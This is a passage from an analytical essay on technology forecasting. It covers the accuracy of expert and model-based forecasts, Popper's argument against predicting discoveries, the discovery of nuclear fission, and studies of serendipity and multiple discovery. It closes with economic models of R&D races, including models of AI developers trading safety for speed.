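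Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, asking many specialists when particular developments will occur over roughly the next thirty years. Its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy later had specialists classify items from the early surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. It found that about two-thirds of the items in the first survey had come at least partly true some two decades later, but fewer than a third had come fully true. Much of the vagueness in these figures is in the "partly realised" category. The figures also include items realised at any time before the assessment, so a development could arrive ten years late and still count.

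| Forecasts | Judges | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 military technologies by 2020 | Ten US Army scientists, for Kott and Perconti | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Japan's first national Delphi survey | Specialists in each field | At least partly realised by the assessment | About two-thirds |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations by 2000 | Eight experts, for Albright | Average grade of "good" or better | About 45% |
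| Gordon and Helmer's dated forecasts | Analysts, for Mullins | Happened within 30% of the time ahead | 18% |

The two highest scores come from scoring rules that do not require the right date. The subjects also differ, so the rules cannot explain the whole difference. Another study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. Experts seem to be better at judging what is possible than how long it will take.

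The evidence on how accuracy changes with the horizon is mixed. Fye and colleagues, including Mullins, also used the 30% rule. About 38% of the forecasts they assessed for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods. In Mullins's later study, which also covered subjects such as population and the economy, the rate was 34% at ten years and 37% beyond twenty. However, the rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so the success rate can hold steady even if longer forecasts miss by more years. The military forecasts and Kahn and Wiener's list cannot settle the question, because the target dates within each vary little or not at all.

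Kott and Perconti found the same difference between fields as Albright. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those on weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. They did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, though they acknowledged that such an omission can be as serious as a false prediction. Even a country that prepares for every predicted weapon can be surprised by a rival that builds something else.

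Expertise may improve forecasts less than expected. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject made no difference.

### Experts compared with simple models

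If experts do best where there is a trend to follow, a formula that extends the trend might do as well as they do. In Mullins's data, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time, nearly three times as often as those from expert opinion. But the trend forecasts were mostly about space technology and the growth of cities, while the expert forecasts included ones about fusion power and personality drugs. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the quality of the method from the difficulty of the questions.

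The 1964 study contains one fairer comparison. Its population panel expected growth to slow and forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Extending the growth rate of the early 1960s, about 2% a year, would have given roughly 6.4 billion, which is much closer. This is a single case, and the same calculation would fail badly if extended another century.

In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) systematically compared expert and model-based forecasts with the actual costs of energy technologies in 2019. They took the expert forecasts from earlier surveys in which specialists had given probability ranges for future costs. They produced the other forecasts for the same technologies, using models of cost trends based on time or cumulative production and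 starting from various past years. Only six technologies had the necessary data.

The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every case, which Meng and colleagues attributed to changes across the energy sector, including government policies and market forces. In their comparison of 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', so the experts were still expressing more confidence despite their worse record.

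The test was small, covering six technologies and one year of outcomes, and the errors are not independent because the same policies and markets affected several of the technologies. Way had also helped to develop models of this type. Still, the experts and models were forecasting the same quantities, which avoids the main weakness of Mullins's comparison. The result applies only to technologies with a cost record. For a device that nobody has built, there is often no practical alternative to expert judgment.

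### Is this kind of foresight impossible in principle?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that there is a logical limit to such forecasts. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can discover the laws of history and use them to predict its course. The argument in the book's preface runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
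2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore a theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, is impossible.
5. Historicism, which aims at such a science, therefore fails.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as a by-product of economic conditions had to accept the first premise. His argument depends mainly on the second. He defended it by arguing that neither scientists nor calculating machines can predict their own future results by scientific methods, because working out today what they will discover tomorrow would mean making the discovery today. He extended this argument to societies of scientists who exchange their results.

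Alasdair MacIntyre gave a simpler version in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has then already invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later. MacIntyre limited the claim to radically new concepts. He also thought historians could explain such an invention afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted it.

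The argument rules out predicting a discovery's full content, but not predicting part of it, such as the goal that led to the transistor. It also applies only to knowledge that is new to everyone. In 1945 American scientists had already built an atomic bomb, so they could predict what Soviet scientists would discover about building one, but they did not know when the Soviet Union would succeed.

Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher who had helped develop the Delphi method at RAND, accepted in *Predicting the Future* (1998) that nobody can know the substance of future discoveries in advance, but he thought people might be able to foresee broader features of scientific progress. Peter Urbach went further in *Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?* (1978), concluding that none of those arguments was valid. Popper himself had said that his argument did not rule out every social forecast,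 and that economists could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions.

Predicting an invention's date, unlike predicting its content, does not amount to making the invention. "There is a 50% chance of a working fusion power station by 2050" does not reveal how to build one. A forecaster can base that probability on the remaining obstacles, the money available and how long similar projects took. If an essential idea is missing, nobody can calculate when someone will think of it, but a probability can allow for that uncertainty. Several people have sometimes made the same discovery independently, which also suggests that timing does not depend wholly on individual inspiration. The poor record of dated forecasts shows that dates are hard to predict, but Popper's argument does not show that predicting them is impossible.

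Average rates of improvement can also be forecast without predicting specific discoveries, as Farmer and Lafond did for the cost of solar modules. Popper objected to forecasts of this kind because a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. This is a good objection to treating falling costs as inevitable. It is weaker against a forecast that gives probabilities based on past forecasting errors, because those errors include cases in which conditions changed. The forecaster still has to assume that such changes will not become much larger or more frequent.

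Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. MacIntyre's story doesn't rule out predicting effects, since people can try to work out an invention's consequences once they can describe it. But those consequences often depend on later inventions, so predicting them means predicting inventions that no one can describe yet.

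There is a further difficulty when the people whose actions matter can read the forecast. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that helped to bring about the events it foretold. One of Gordon and Helmer's panellists raised a similar objection, that stating a probability might change it and so make the forecast circular. Their reply used an argument that the economist Herbert Simon had applied to election forecasts in 1954. Let *x* be the published probability of an event and *f*(*x*) the actual probability once people have reacted. A consistent forecast is one for which

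*f*(*x*) = *x*

Suppose a laboratory's chance of success falls as the published forecast rises, because rivals try harder to stop it. If a forecast of *x* makes the actual chance *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*, publishing 80% would reduce the chance to 32%. But publishing 50% would make it 50%, so a forecaster who understood the reaction could publish an accurate forecast.

This solution requires the reaction to be gradual. Suppose a rival government does nothing if the published figure is 50% or lower, which leaves the laboratory with a 70% chance of success. Above 50%, the government sabotages the work and cuts the chance to 30%. No published figure can then be correct, because anything up to 50% is too low and anything above 50% is too high. A forecaster could still be right by keeping the forecast secret, as military planners usually do. But the forecaster would have to estimate the rival's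 threshold for acting, which the rival wants to conceal. MacIntyre pointed to this kind of problem when he observed that opponents have good reason to hide their own plans while trying to predict each other's.

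## How much depends on discoveries nobody planned?

If Popper was right that nobody can predict a discovery's content, some discoveries will take everyone by surprise. Their importance depends on how often they change what people can build. Nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus into two large pieces, is a useful case because historians know in detail what physicists expected beforehand and what they did afterwards.

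### Nuclear fission

By the early 1930s physicists had known for about thirty years that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, but had no practical way to release it. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. With protons of a million electron volts each, the experiment would use about six million times as much energy as it released. In September 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who thought atomic energy was usable with existing means and knowledge was "talking moonshine".

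Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, collected four decades of opinions on whether people could harness atomic energy. Albert Einstein compared splitting atoms to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote useful energy seemed. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to harness the atom, but only after travelling to the Moon. Others were more hopeful, but Badash and colleagues found that all the optimistic claims relied on making known processes more efficient. Experiments had only knocked small particles out of a nucleus, and almost nobody imagined that a large piece could break off. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested this in 1934, but she did not test the idea and others did not take it up.

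The physicist Leo Szilard came closest to foreseeing what would happen. In *England 1933*, a later recollection, he described realising how a chain reaction might work while walking through London and thinking about Rutherford's remark. It needed an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He applied for a British patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, asks whether the idea amounted to a bomb or even a reactor, given that fission was still unknown. Szilard had worked out what the missing discovery would have to do, but not what it was. His candidates, beryllium and indium, did not work, and in the last days of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

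By then the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had made the discovery in Berlin while looking for something else. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had earlier fired neutrons at uranium and apparently produced new, heavier elements. Hahn, Strassmann and the physicist Lise Meitner, who fled Germany in 1938, had spent years trying to identify the products, some of which seemed to be radium. Chemists isolated radium by crystallising it with barium, which behaves similarly, and then separating the two. In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann found that the radioactivity stayed with the barium and had to conclude that the "radium" was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had stretched like a drop of liquid and split, releasing about 200 million electron volts. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr said that they should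 have seen it before.

Other laboratories reacted within days. Frisch confirmed the result by experiment on 13 January 1939, physicists at Columbia University on 25 January, and at least two more American groups on 28 January. Physicists then needed to know whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 22 April a French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie reported an average of 3.5 per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later, chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked other departments to secure Belgian uranium, and on 29 April a conference arranged by the German education ministry decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. The US Navy had heard from Fermi in March and offered $1,500 for research. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that a bomb could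 now destroy a city.

Many physicists still doubted that anyone could build such a bomb soon, and Bohr thought it would take the entire efforts of a country. But they were now arguing about engineering and cost, which experts can estimate, even if badly, whereas in 1937 they had not known there was anything to estimate.

### Tracing innovations back to their sources

Fission is one dramatic case. In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how often useful technology comes from research with no practical purpose, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

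The Defense Department's Project Hindsight, which first reported in 1966, examined 20 weapon systems. Teams of scientists and engineers identified about 700 pieces of research or development that had made the systems possible, and what had motivated each one. Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the work, reported in 1967 that nearly 95% had been motivated by a recognised defence need. Only 0.3%, or about two, came from undirected science.

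The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, responded with TRACES (1968), short for *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*. Researchers hired by the NSF traced the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for studying reactive molecules). They classified about 70% of the 341 events they found as "non-mission" research, done for knowledge rather than for an application.

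With the help of physicians, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps chose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, then selected 529 key articles that contributed to them. They reported in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976) that 41% of the articles described research that had no clinical aim at the time.

| Study | What the researchers traced | How far back they looked | Share with no practical aim |
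|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | About 700 events behind 20 weapon systems | About 20 years | 0.3% |
| TRACES | 341 events behind five civilian innovations | More than a century | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 529 articles behind ten medical advances | No fixed limit | 41% |

Much of the contradiction between Hindsight and TRACES comes from how far back each study looked (third column). In TRACES, non-mission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight mostly stopped at about 20 years, so it would have missed that peak even if weapons had the same pattern of earlier research as video recorders. A study that traced a warhead of the early 1960s back only to 1945 would leave out the discovery of fission.

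Sherwin and Isenson knew this, and wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. Even highly applied research often took 5 to 10 years to become part of a larger system, so they were not surprised that isolated pieces of undirected science rarely did so within 20. They thought such science reached engineers mainly in an organised form, as established theory or through textbooks and university courses, but their method did not count that contribution.

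A long window has its own bias toward non-mission research, because the earliest contributors worked before anyone had thought of the final product. TRACES went back to the 1850s, long before anyone could have wanted a video recorder, and this partly explains its high share of non-mission research.

Counting events equally also distorts the totals. The transistor, one of Hindsight's few science events, counted the same as a modest improvement to a component. The samples differed too, since weapons are large assemblies of existing parts and the NSF's five innovations were new kinds of product or technique. Each agency found evidence for the kind of research it already funded.

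None of these studies directly measured surprise. A scientist with no practical aim may find what they expected, while an engineer working to a deadline may stumble on something new. Comroe and Dripps's figures show that "basic" doesn't mean "unplanned". They classed 62% of their key articles as basic research, but 59% had a clinical aim, so at least 21% were both. People still dispute the study. *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (Speaking of Research, 2010) answered a critic more than thirty years after the study appeared.

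All three also started from successes and worked backwards, so they could show where useful things came from, but not what proportion of undirected research ever became useful.

### Research that pays off in another field

Starting from the grants avoids that problem. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. They linked each grant to the articles that acknowledged it, and those articles to the company patents that cited them. They did not assume in advance which disease a patent would concern or how long it would take to appear.

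This link alone would not show that the money caused the patents, since the NIH might favour fields that were about to succeed anyway. To address this, Azoulay and colleagues used the way the NIH awards grants. Review panels score applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so a field that happens to have more of its applications just above the cut-off gets a windfall. The study compared fields that had received larger and smaller windfalls.

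They estimated that an extra $10 million produced 2.7 more company patents. Separate estimates gave 1.4 patents in the disease area funded and 2.2 in others. These add up to more than 2.7, so the split is only rough. A simpler method that didn't use the windfalls gave 2.7 and 2.3. About half of the patents therefore fell outside the disease area funded, and a study that looked only within each disease would miss them.

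The scientists involved expected some of this. A grant's "disease" is determined by the institute that funded it, and the National Cancer Institute might fund work on cell division in frog embryos that was clearly relevant to other conditions. The result shows that the benefits of research spread widely, but not that this was unexpected.

They also found that the estimated effect of funding barely changed when they added controls for how promising each disease and scientific field was at the time. One explanation they offered is that the NIH could not tell in advance which fields had the most potential. Some of the same economists had earlier studied 365,380 NIH grants. SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, reported in *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) that about 31% of those grants produced research that company patents later cited, with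 about 35% for disease-oriented grants and 30% for the rest. Knowing whether a grant had a medical target therefore also does little to help predict whether a company will use the result.

Serendipity, the making of valuable discoveries by accident, is a common argument against directing research towards chosen goals. Sampat and Yaqub object that it is "a hypothesis, not a fact". Part of the trouble is that the word covers several things, and Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, separated four of them:

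- **Walpolian:** researchers looking for one thing find the answer to a different problem.
- **Mertonian:** researchers solve the problem they were working on, but by an unexpected route.
- **Bushian:** research with no particular target solves a problem that people already have.
- **Stephanian:** research with no particular target solves a problem that only arises later.

Fission was a Walpolian discovery, meaning one made while looking for something else. Hahn and Strassmann had a definite target, and the discovery came from pursuing it carefully enough to notice that the chemistry did not match what they expected.

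In *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), Yaqub and colleagues tested how often medical research strays from its stated subject. They compared the disease categories of more than 90,000 NIH grants from 2008 to 2016 with those of over 1.2 million resulting articles. *Unexpected discoveries*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reports that applied research had only slightly fewer unexpected findings than basic research. Calls for proposals on a specific topic led to more of them than open calls did. This counts against the view that targeting research prevents surprises. However, it may partly reflect how unexpectedness was measured, because a narrower target leaves more results outside it, and some applicants may describe their existing interests in whatever terms a call requires.

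Scientists' own accounts give a much lower figure. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) cite a study by Juan Miguel Campanario of 205 commentaries in which scientists explained how their highly cited papers came about. Only 17, or 8.3%, mentioned chance or luck. This figure is compatible with the higher ones, because scientists may prefer to remember good judgement and because a paper can become relevant to a second disease without any accident.

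### Would someone else have found it?

An accidental discovery makes the future less predictable only if things would have gone differently without the accident. If several groups are close to the same result, luck may determine which of them finds it first but have little effect on when it is found.

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made this argument in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, the telephone and natural selection. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that such "multiples" are the normal case and that many discoveries look like exceptions only because other researchers dropped the same work after somebody published first. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers,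 51 had three and 34 had more.

A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. The historian Derek de Solla Price and later the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton approached this by asking what pure chance would produce. Suppose each available discovery attracts an average of μ successful finders over some period, and that they work independently. The probability that exactly k people find it is then

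P(k) = e^(−μ)·μ^k / k!

In this model the ratio of triple to double discoveries is μ/3. Merton's ratio was 51 to 179, which makes μ about 0.85. With that value, 43% of the available discoveries would go unmade during the period, 36% would have one discoverer and 21% would have two or more. A little over a third of the discoveries made would be multiples, which is a large share but well short of Merton's claim that multiples are the rule.

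The model is too simple. It predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers, but Merton's list has eleven. Some discoveries must have been much easier to make than others, perhaps because a new instrument or result had put them within everyone's reach. Removing any one scientist would have made almost no difference to those discoveries. Others may have depended heavily on one person, and an average of 0.85 doesn't show these differences.

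More recent evidence has not produced a reliable rate. Warren Hagstrom's survey of academic scientists, published in 1974, found that most had at least once seen someone else publish their result first. But a scientist who publishes dozens of papers can have that experience even if multiples are rare. Michaël Bikard, in *Idea Twins* (2020), found thousands of simultaneous discoveries by looking for papers that later authors regularly cite together for the same finding. This method picks up recent and obscure cases that Merton's historical sources would have missed, but it doesn't show how many discoveries someone else would have made if the first finder had not published.

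Discoveries described as "simultaneous" were also often made years apart. Only about a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, and about a third were ten or more years apart. Although a decade is short in the history of science, it is a long time for a company with a patent or a country at war.

Fermi's group began splitting uranium in 1934 without realising it. In 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savitch, in Paris, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons made a product that behaved like lanthanum, a much lighter element, but they did not realise that the uranium had split. At Berkeley, Philip Abelson was already studying uranium under neutron bombardment, and soon after hearing that fission had been discovered, he identified one of the products as iodine. With so many people so close, someone would probably have discovered fission within a few years of 1938 anyway. But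 if Fermi had recognised it in 1934, several governments could have had five years of peacetime to work on a bomb. If everyone had missed it until 1942, there would probably have been no bomb before the war ended.

### Sudden jumps in performance

Unplanned discoveries would make forecasting especially hard if they often pushed a technology far ahead of its trend. For *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps and measured each by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same improvement. They found ten clear cases of more than a hundred years' progress at once, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Because they looked for likely examples, these figures show that large jumps happen, but they don't show how often an ordinary technology has one.

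Few of the ten came from a surprise in the laboratory. The ten include the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile. These were all planned projects that people could watch being built, or at least argue about whether they would work. The two that depended most directly on new science were nuclear weapons and a ceramic that in 1987 became the first material to superconduct (carry current without resistance) above the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Physicists had been searching for warmer superconductors for decades but were surprised by the kind of material that worked, so the discovery was Mertonian in Yaqub's terms.

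Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the measure. The first atomic bombs were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive. Grace and colleagues found no clear jump in energy per dollar, although their evidence on cost was weak. A forecaster in 1935 who extended the price trend for explosives could have been roughly right about the price in 1945 without foreseeing the atomic bomb.

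## What does theory say a rival does to speed and direction?

The best amount for a laboratory to spend on seeking a discovery depends on who else is looking for it, though no amount of spending can fix the date of the discovery. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s with models of R&D races. In the simplest models, a laboratory's spending determines its hazard rate, or yearly chance of success. In later models, rivals can watch each other, choose between problems or share the risk of a disaster.

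### The basic race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined several identical firms competing for one prize. Each firm pays a sum at the start, which buys it a constant hazard rate, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A year later Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, added a running cost that firms pay until somebody wins. If the running cost is the only one, a laboratory's expected profit is

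V = (h·P − x) / (r + h + a)

where P is the prize, h is the laboratory's hazard rate, x is what it pays each year for that rate, a is the combined hazard rate of its rivals and r is the discount rate. The top line is the profit it expects per year while the race lasts. The race ends at the rate h + a, and the laboratory discounts later money at the rate r, so a larger bottom line means fewer years of that profit.

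Suppose x = ½·c·h², so doubling the hazard rate quadruples the cost. Let P be 100, c be 400 and r be 5%. A hazard rate of 10% a year then costs 2 a year, and a rate of 20% costs 8.

The laboratory should raise h until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in. The extra cost is c·h. The benefit is the gain from succeeding now, which is the prize minus V, the value of still being in an unfinished race. The best choice therefore satisfies

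c·h = P − V

If two laboratories act together, their unfinished project is worth 64 to the pair. Success would add 36, so each chooses a hazard rate of 36/400, or 0.09, and they expect to succeed in 5.6 years. If they are rivals, competing is worth only 28 to each, because the other may win. Winning would add 72, so each chooses a hazard rate of 0.18 and the expected wait falls to 2.8 years. Their joint payoff also falls, from 64 to 56.

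| | Hazard rate of each laboratory | Expected wait | Spending per year, all laboratories | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory alone | 0.12 | 8.6 years | 2.7 | 54 |
| Two acting together | 0.09 | 5.6 years | 3.2 | 64 |
| Two rivals | 0.18 | 2.8 years | 12.9 | 56 |
| Three rivals | 0.20 | 1.6 years | 25.1 | 55 |

The rivals spend four times as much per year as the cooperating pair, for half as long. Each rival spends partly for the chance to take the prize from the other, which doesn't increase their combined payoff.

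In this example each laboratory works harder when a rival appears. Lee and Wilde found the same in general, but Loury had earlier found that each firm spends less as more firms join. The results differ because the models assume firms pay at different times. A rival makes a firm that pays everything at the start more likely to waste its money, while a firm that pays as it goes can stop paying once a rival succeeds. A laboratory that has to build a reactor before it can begin is closer to Loury's case, and one that mainly pays salaries is closer to Lee and Wilde's. In both models the discovery comes sooner on average when there are more firms, and each firm spends more than would be best for the group.

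A race that is wasteful for the laboratories may still be good for everyone else. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, cite an estimate that innovations return about twice as much to society as to the innovators. If the invention in the example is worth 200 to society and the prize is still 100, the race yields a net benefit of 144 and cooperation yields 142. The best hazard rate for society would be about 0.135 for each laboratory, which is between the racing and cooperative rates. So in this model, whether racing is too fast depends on how much of the invention's value the winner can keep.

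### How much of the date is luck

Even a forecaster who knew the rivals' hazard rates exactly could not predict the date of success precisely. With a combined rate of 0.36 per year, the median time to the first success is 1.9 years, but there is a 5% chance that someone succeeds within about 0.14 years and a 5% chance that nobody has succeeded after 8.3 years. Under a constant hazard rate, the later limit is about 58 times the earlier one, however much the laboratories spend.

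A single completion date is therefore weak evidence of whether there was a race. If the cooperating pair and the racing pair worked on the same problem without either pair affecting the other, the cooperating pair would finish first about a third of the time.

The range would be narrower if the work required several successive steps. With four equal steps and the same average of 2.8 years, the 5–95% range would be about 1 to 5.4 years. A constant hazard rate suits a search that could succeed on any day, such as screening chemicals for a drug, better than it suits building a rocket.

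### When rivals can watch each other

A constant hazard rate also means that no competitor can be ahead. A laboratory that has worked for five years without success has the same chance of succeeding next year as one that has just started. To study leads, economists needed models in which past work improves a laboratory's chances.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) assumes that a firm's hazard rate, its chance of succeeding at any moment if it hasn't already, rises with experience. Two firms do research at the same fixed intensity, but one starts slightly earlier. The prize is large enough to make the research profitable for one firm, but not for two. Research loses money at first, when success is unlikely, and becomes profitable only once a firm has enough experience.

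They found that the firm that starts later drops out immediately, however small the other's head start. The argument runs backwards from a later point in the race:

1. At some level of experience, a firm expects to break even by continuing to the end, even if its rival continues too.
2. The leader reaches that level first. From then on it will not leave.
3. The follower has less experience at that moment, so it would lose money by continuing, and it leaves.
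4. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the follower has no reason to spend anything on getting there.

The follower might have almost as good a chance of making the discovery as the leader, because luck still matters. It leaves because it can never become the favourite. The result is a monopoly, although an observer who counted the firms able to enter would have expected a contest. In the worked example above, the same change from two rivals to one laboratory would lengthen the expected wait from 2.8 years to 8.6. (That prize is large enough to support two, so neither would actually leave.)

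A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues model research in two stages, where a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. A follower that is lucky in the first stage jumps ahead and may then drive out the former leader. The follower leaves at once, stays for a limited time, or stays unless the leader completes the first stage early, depending on the costs and the prize.

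Secrecy can have the same effect. If a firm sees its rival's work only after a delay, a follower can speed up and catch up before the leader reacts. As the delay shrinks to nothing, the tiny head start becomes decisive again, so better information about rivals can reduce competition.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies races with several stages, in which firms choose their effort and each stage ends at a random time. According to *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), the follower in such models spends less than the leader, so it tends to fall further behind. Firms compete hardest when they are level, and once one pulls ahead, it has effectively won.

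Doraszelski thought this did not fit cases such as the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which sped up after a private company challenged it. In his model a firm's hazard rate is

hazard rate = λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current effort and z is its stock of knowledge from past effort. The weights λ and γ determine how much each matters, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as the stock grows. If γ is zero, past effort is irrelevant and the model becomes a race like Lee and Wilde's. If γ is positive, a firm with a large stock has a good chance of winning even if it does little more, so it eases off. The follower has no such cushion, and eventually works harder than the leader.

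However, the follower may work less than the leader early on if knowledge becomes more useful as it accumulates. When its rival's knowledge increases, a firm works harder if its own stock of knowledge is large, but less if its own stock is small. Doraszelski could not solve the equations exactly, so he computed the results for particular examples and then checked them more widely.

Theory therefore does not settle whether a laboratory that falls behind will give up or try harder. A forecaster would need to know whether the follower can still overtake, how much of the leader's past work still counts, and what each side can see. Outsiders usually know little about any of these.

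### Which problems rivals choose

Rivals also affect the direction of research, because a problem becomes less attractive to a laboratory when others are likely to solve it first. The laboratory considers only its own chance of winning, not how joining a crowded race lowers everyone else's.

Hopenhayn and Squintani show this with two researchers and two problems. A researcher working alone on either problem solves it with probability p, and two working on the same one solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because some of their effort overlaps. Solving the better problem is worth H and solving the other is worth L. Both researchers should work on the better problem only if the second one adds enough there:

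(q − p)·H ≥ p·L

But a researcher who joins the better problem can expect half of the total value there, so both will choose it if

½·q·H ≥ p·L

The second condition is easier to meet, because q/2 is larger than q − p. If p is 50%, q is 75%, H is 100 and L is 70, splitting up is the best plan and is worth 85 on average. But a researcher expects 37.5 from joining the other on the better problem and 35 from working on the neglected one, so both choose the better problem and the expected total drops to 75.

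Competition causes further losses over time. When one researcher solves a problem, everyone else working on it bears the cost of switching to another. Competitors also rush to solve good problems that could have waited, because someone else may solve them first. The total amount of research in the model is fixed, so the inefficiency comes entirely from how researchers divide themselves among problems. Patents do not correct this, because they grant rights over solutions and not over unsolved problems.

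A race can also push laboratories towards easy problems. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race for inventions that are easy but less valuable, and also work on difficult inventions if they can keep more of the value. An invented example shows how speed can beat value. Two laboratories each choose between a quick treatment for a disease, with a hazard rate of 0.5 and a value of 55, and a slower but better one, with a hazard rate of 0.1 and a value of 100. Whichever arrives first takes the market. With a 5% discount rate and no costs, the expected payoffs are:

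| | Choose the quick treatment | Choose the better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 50 | 67 |
| Rival works on the better treatment | 42 | 40 |
| Rival works on the quick treatment | 26 | 15 |

A laboratory with no rival would develop the better treatment, but one with a rival does better with the quick treatment, whichever the rival chooses. Both laboratories therefore work on the quick treatment and expect 26 each, although they would expect 40 each if both worked on the better one. A larger prize does not necessarily help. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that the high payoffs in a crisis attract more competitors, which speeds up innovation but shifts effort towards quicker but less promising inventions. They applied their model to the choice between vaccines and other treatments for Covid-19.

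This is hard to correct through policy. According to Bryan and Lemus, a full correction would have to depend on the inventions that firms could have made but did not, and patents and prizes reward only inventions that exist.

Competition can also make firms stop improving an invention too early. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models a firm that can improve an invention before patenting it, at the risk that a rival will patent first. Fitted to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, the model estimates that the best research time was 43% longer than the time firms took, and that the inventions they patented were worth 62% as much as the best ones would have been. The paper had no direct data on how quickly an unpatented seed improves, but its results suggest that a race can bring an invention forward partly by making it worse.

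### Adding a danger that everyone shares

In the models so far, the worst outcome for a laboratory is losing the race, but some technologies could cause a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever is responsible. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models AI developers who each decide how much safety to give up for speed. Each has a reason to take less care because arriving first is valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits this as the first formal model of a "race to the bottom" towards superhuman AI. Each developer decides only once, so the model cannot show how they would respond to each other over time.

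*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide their resources once between speed and safety, here in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases both total speed and risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, and calls the conditions under which firms race despite expecting harm the "suicide region".

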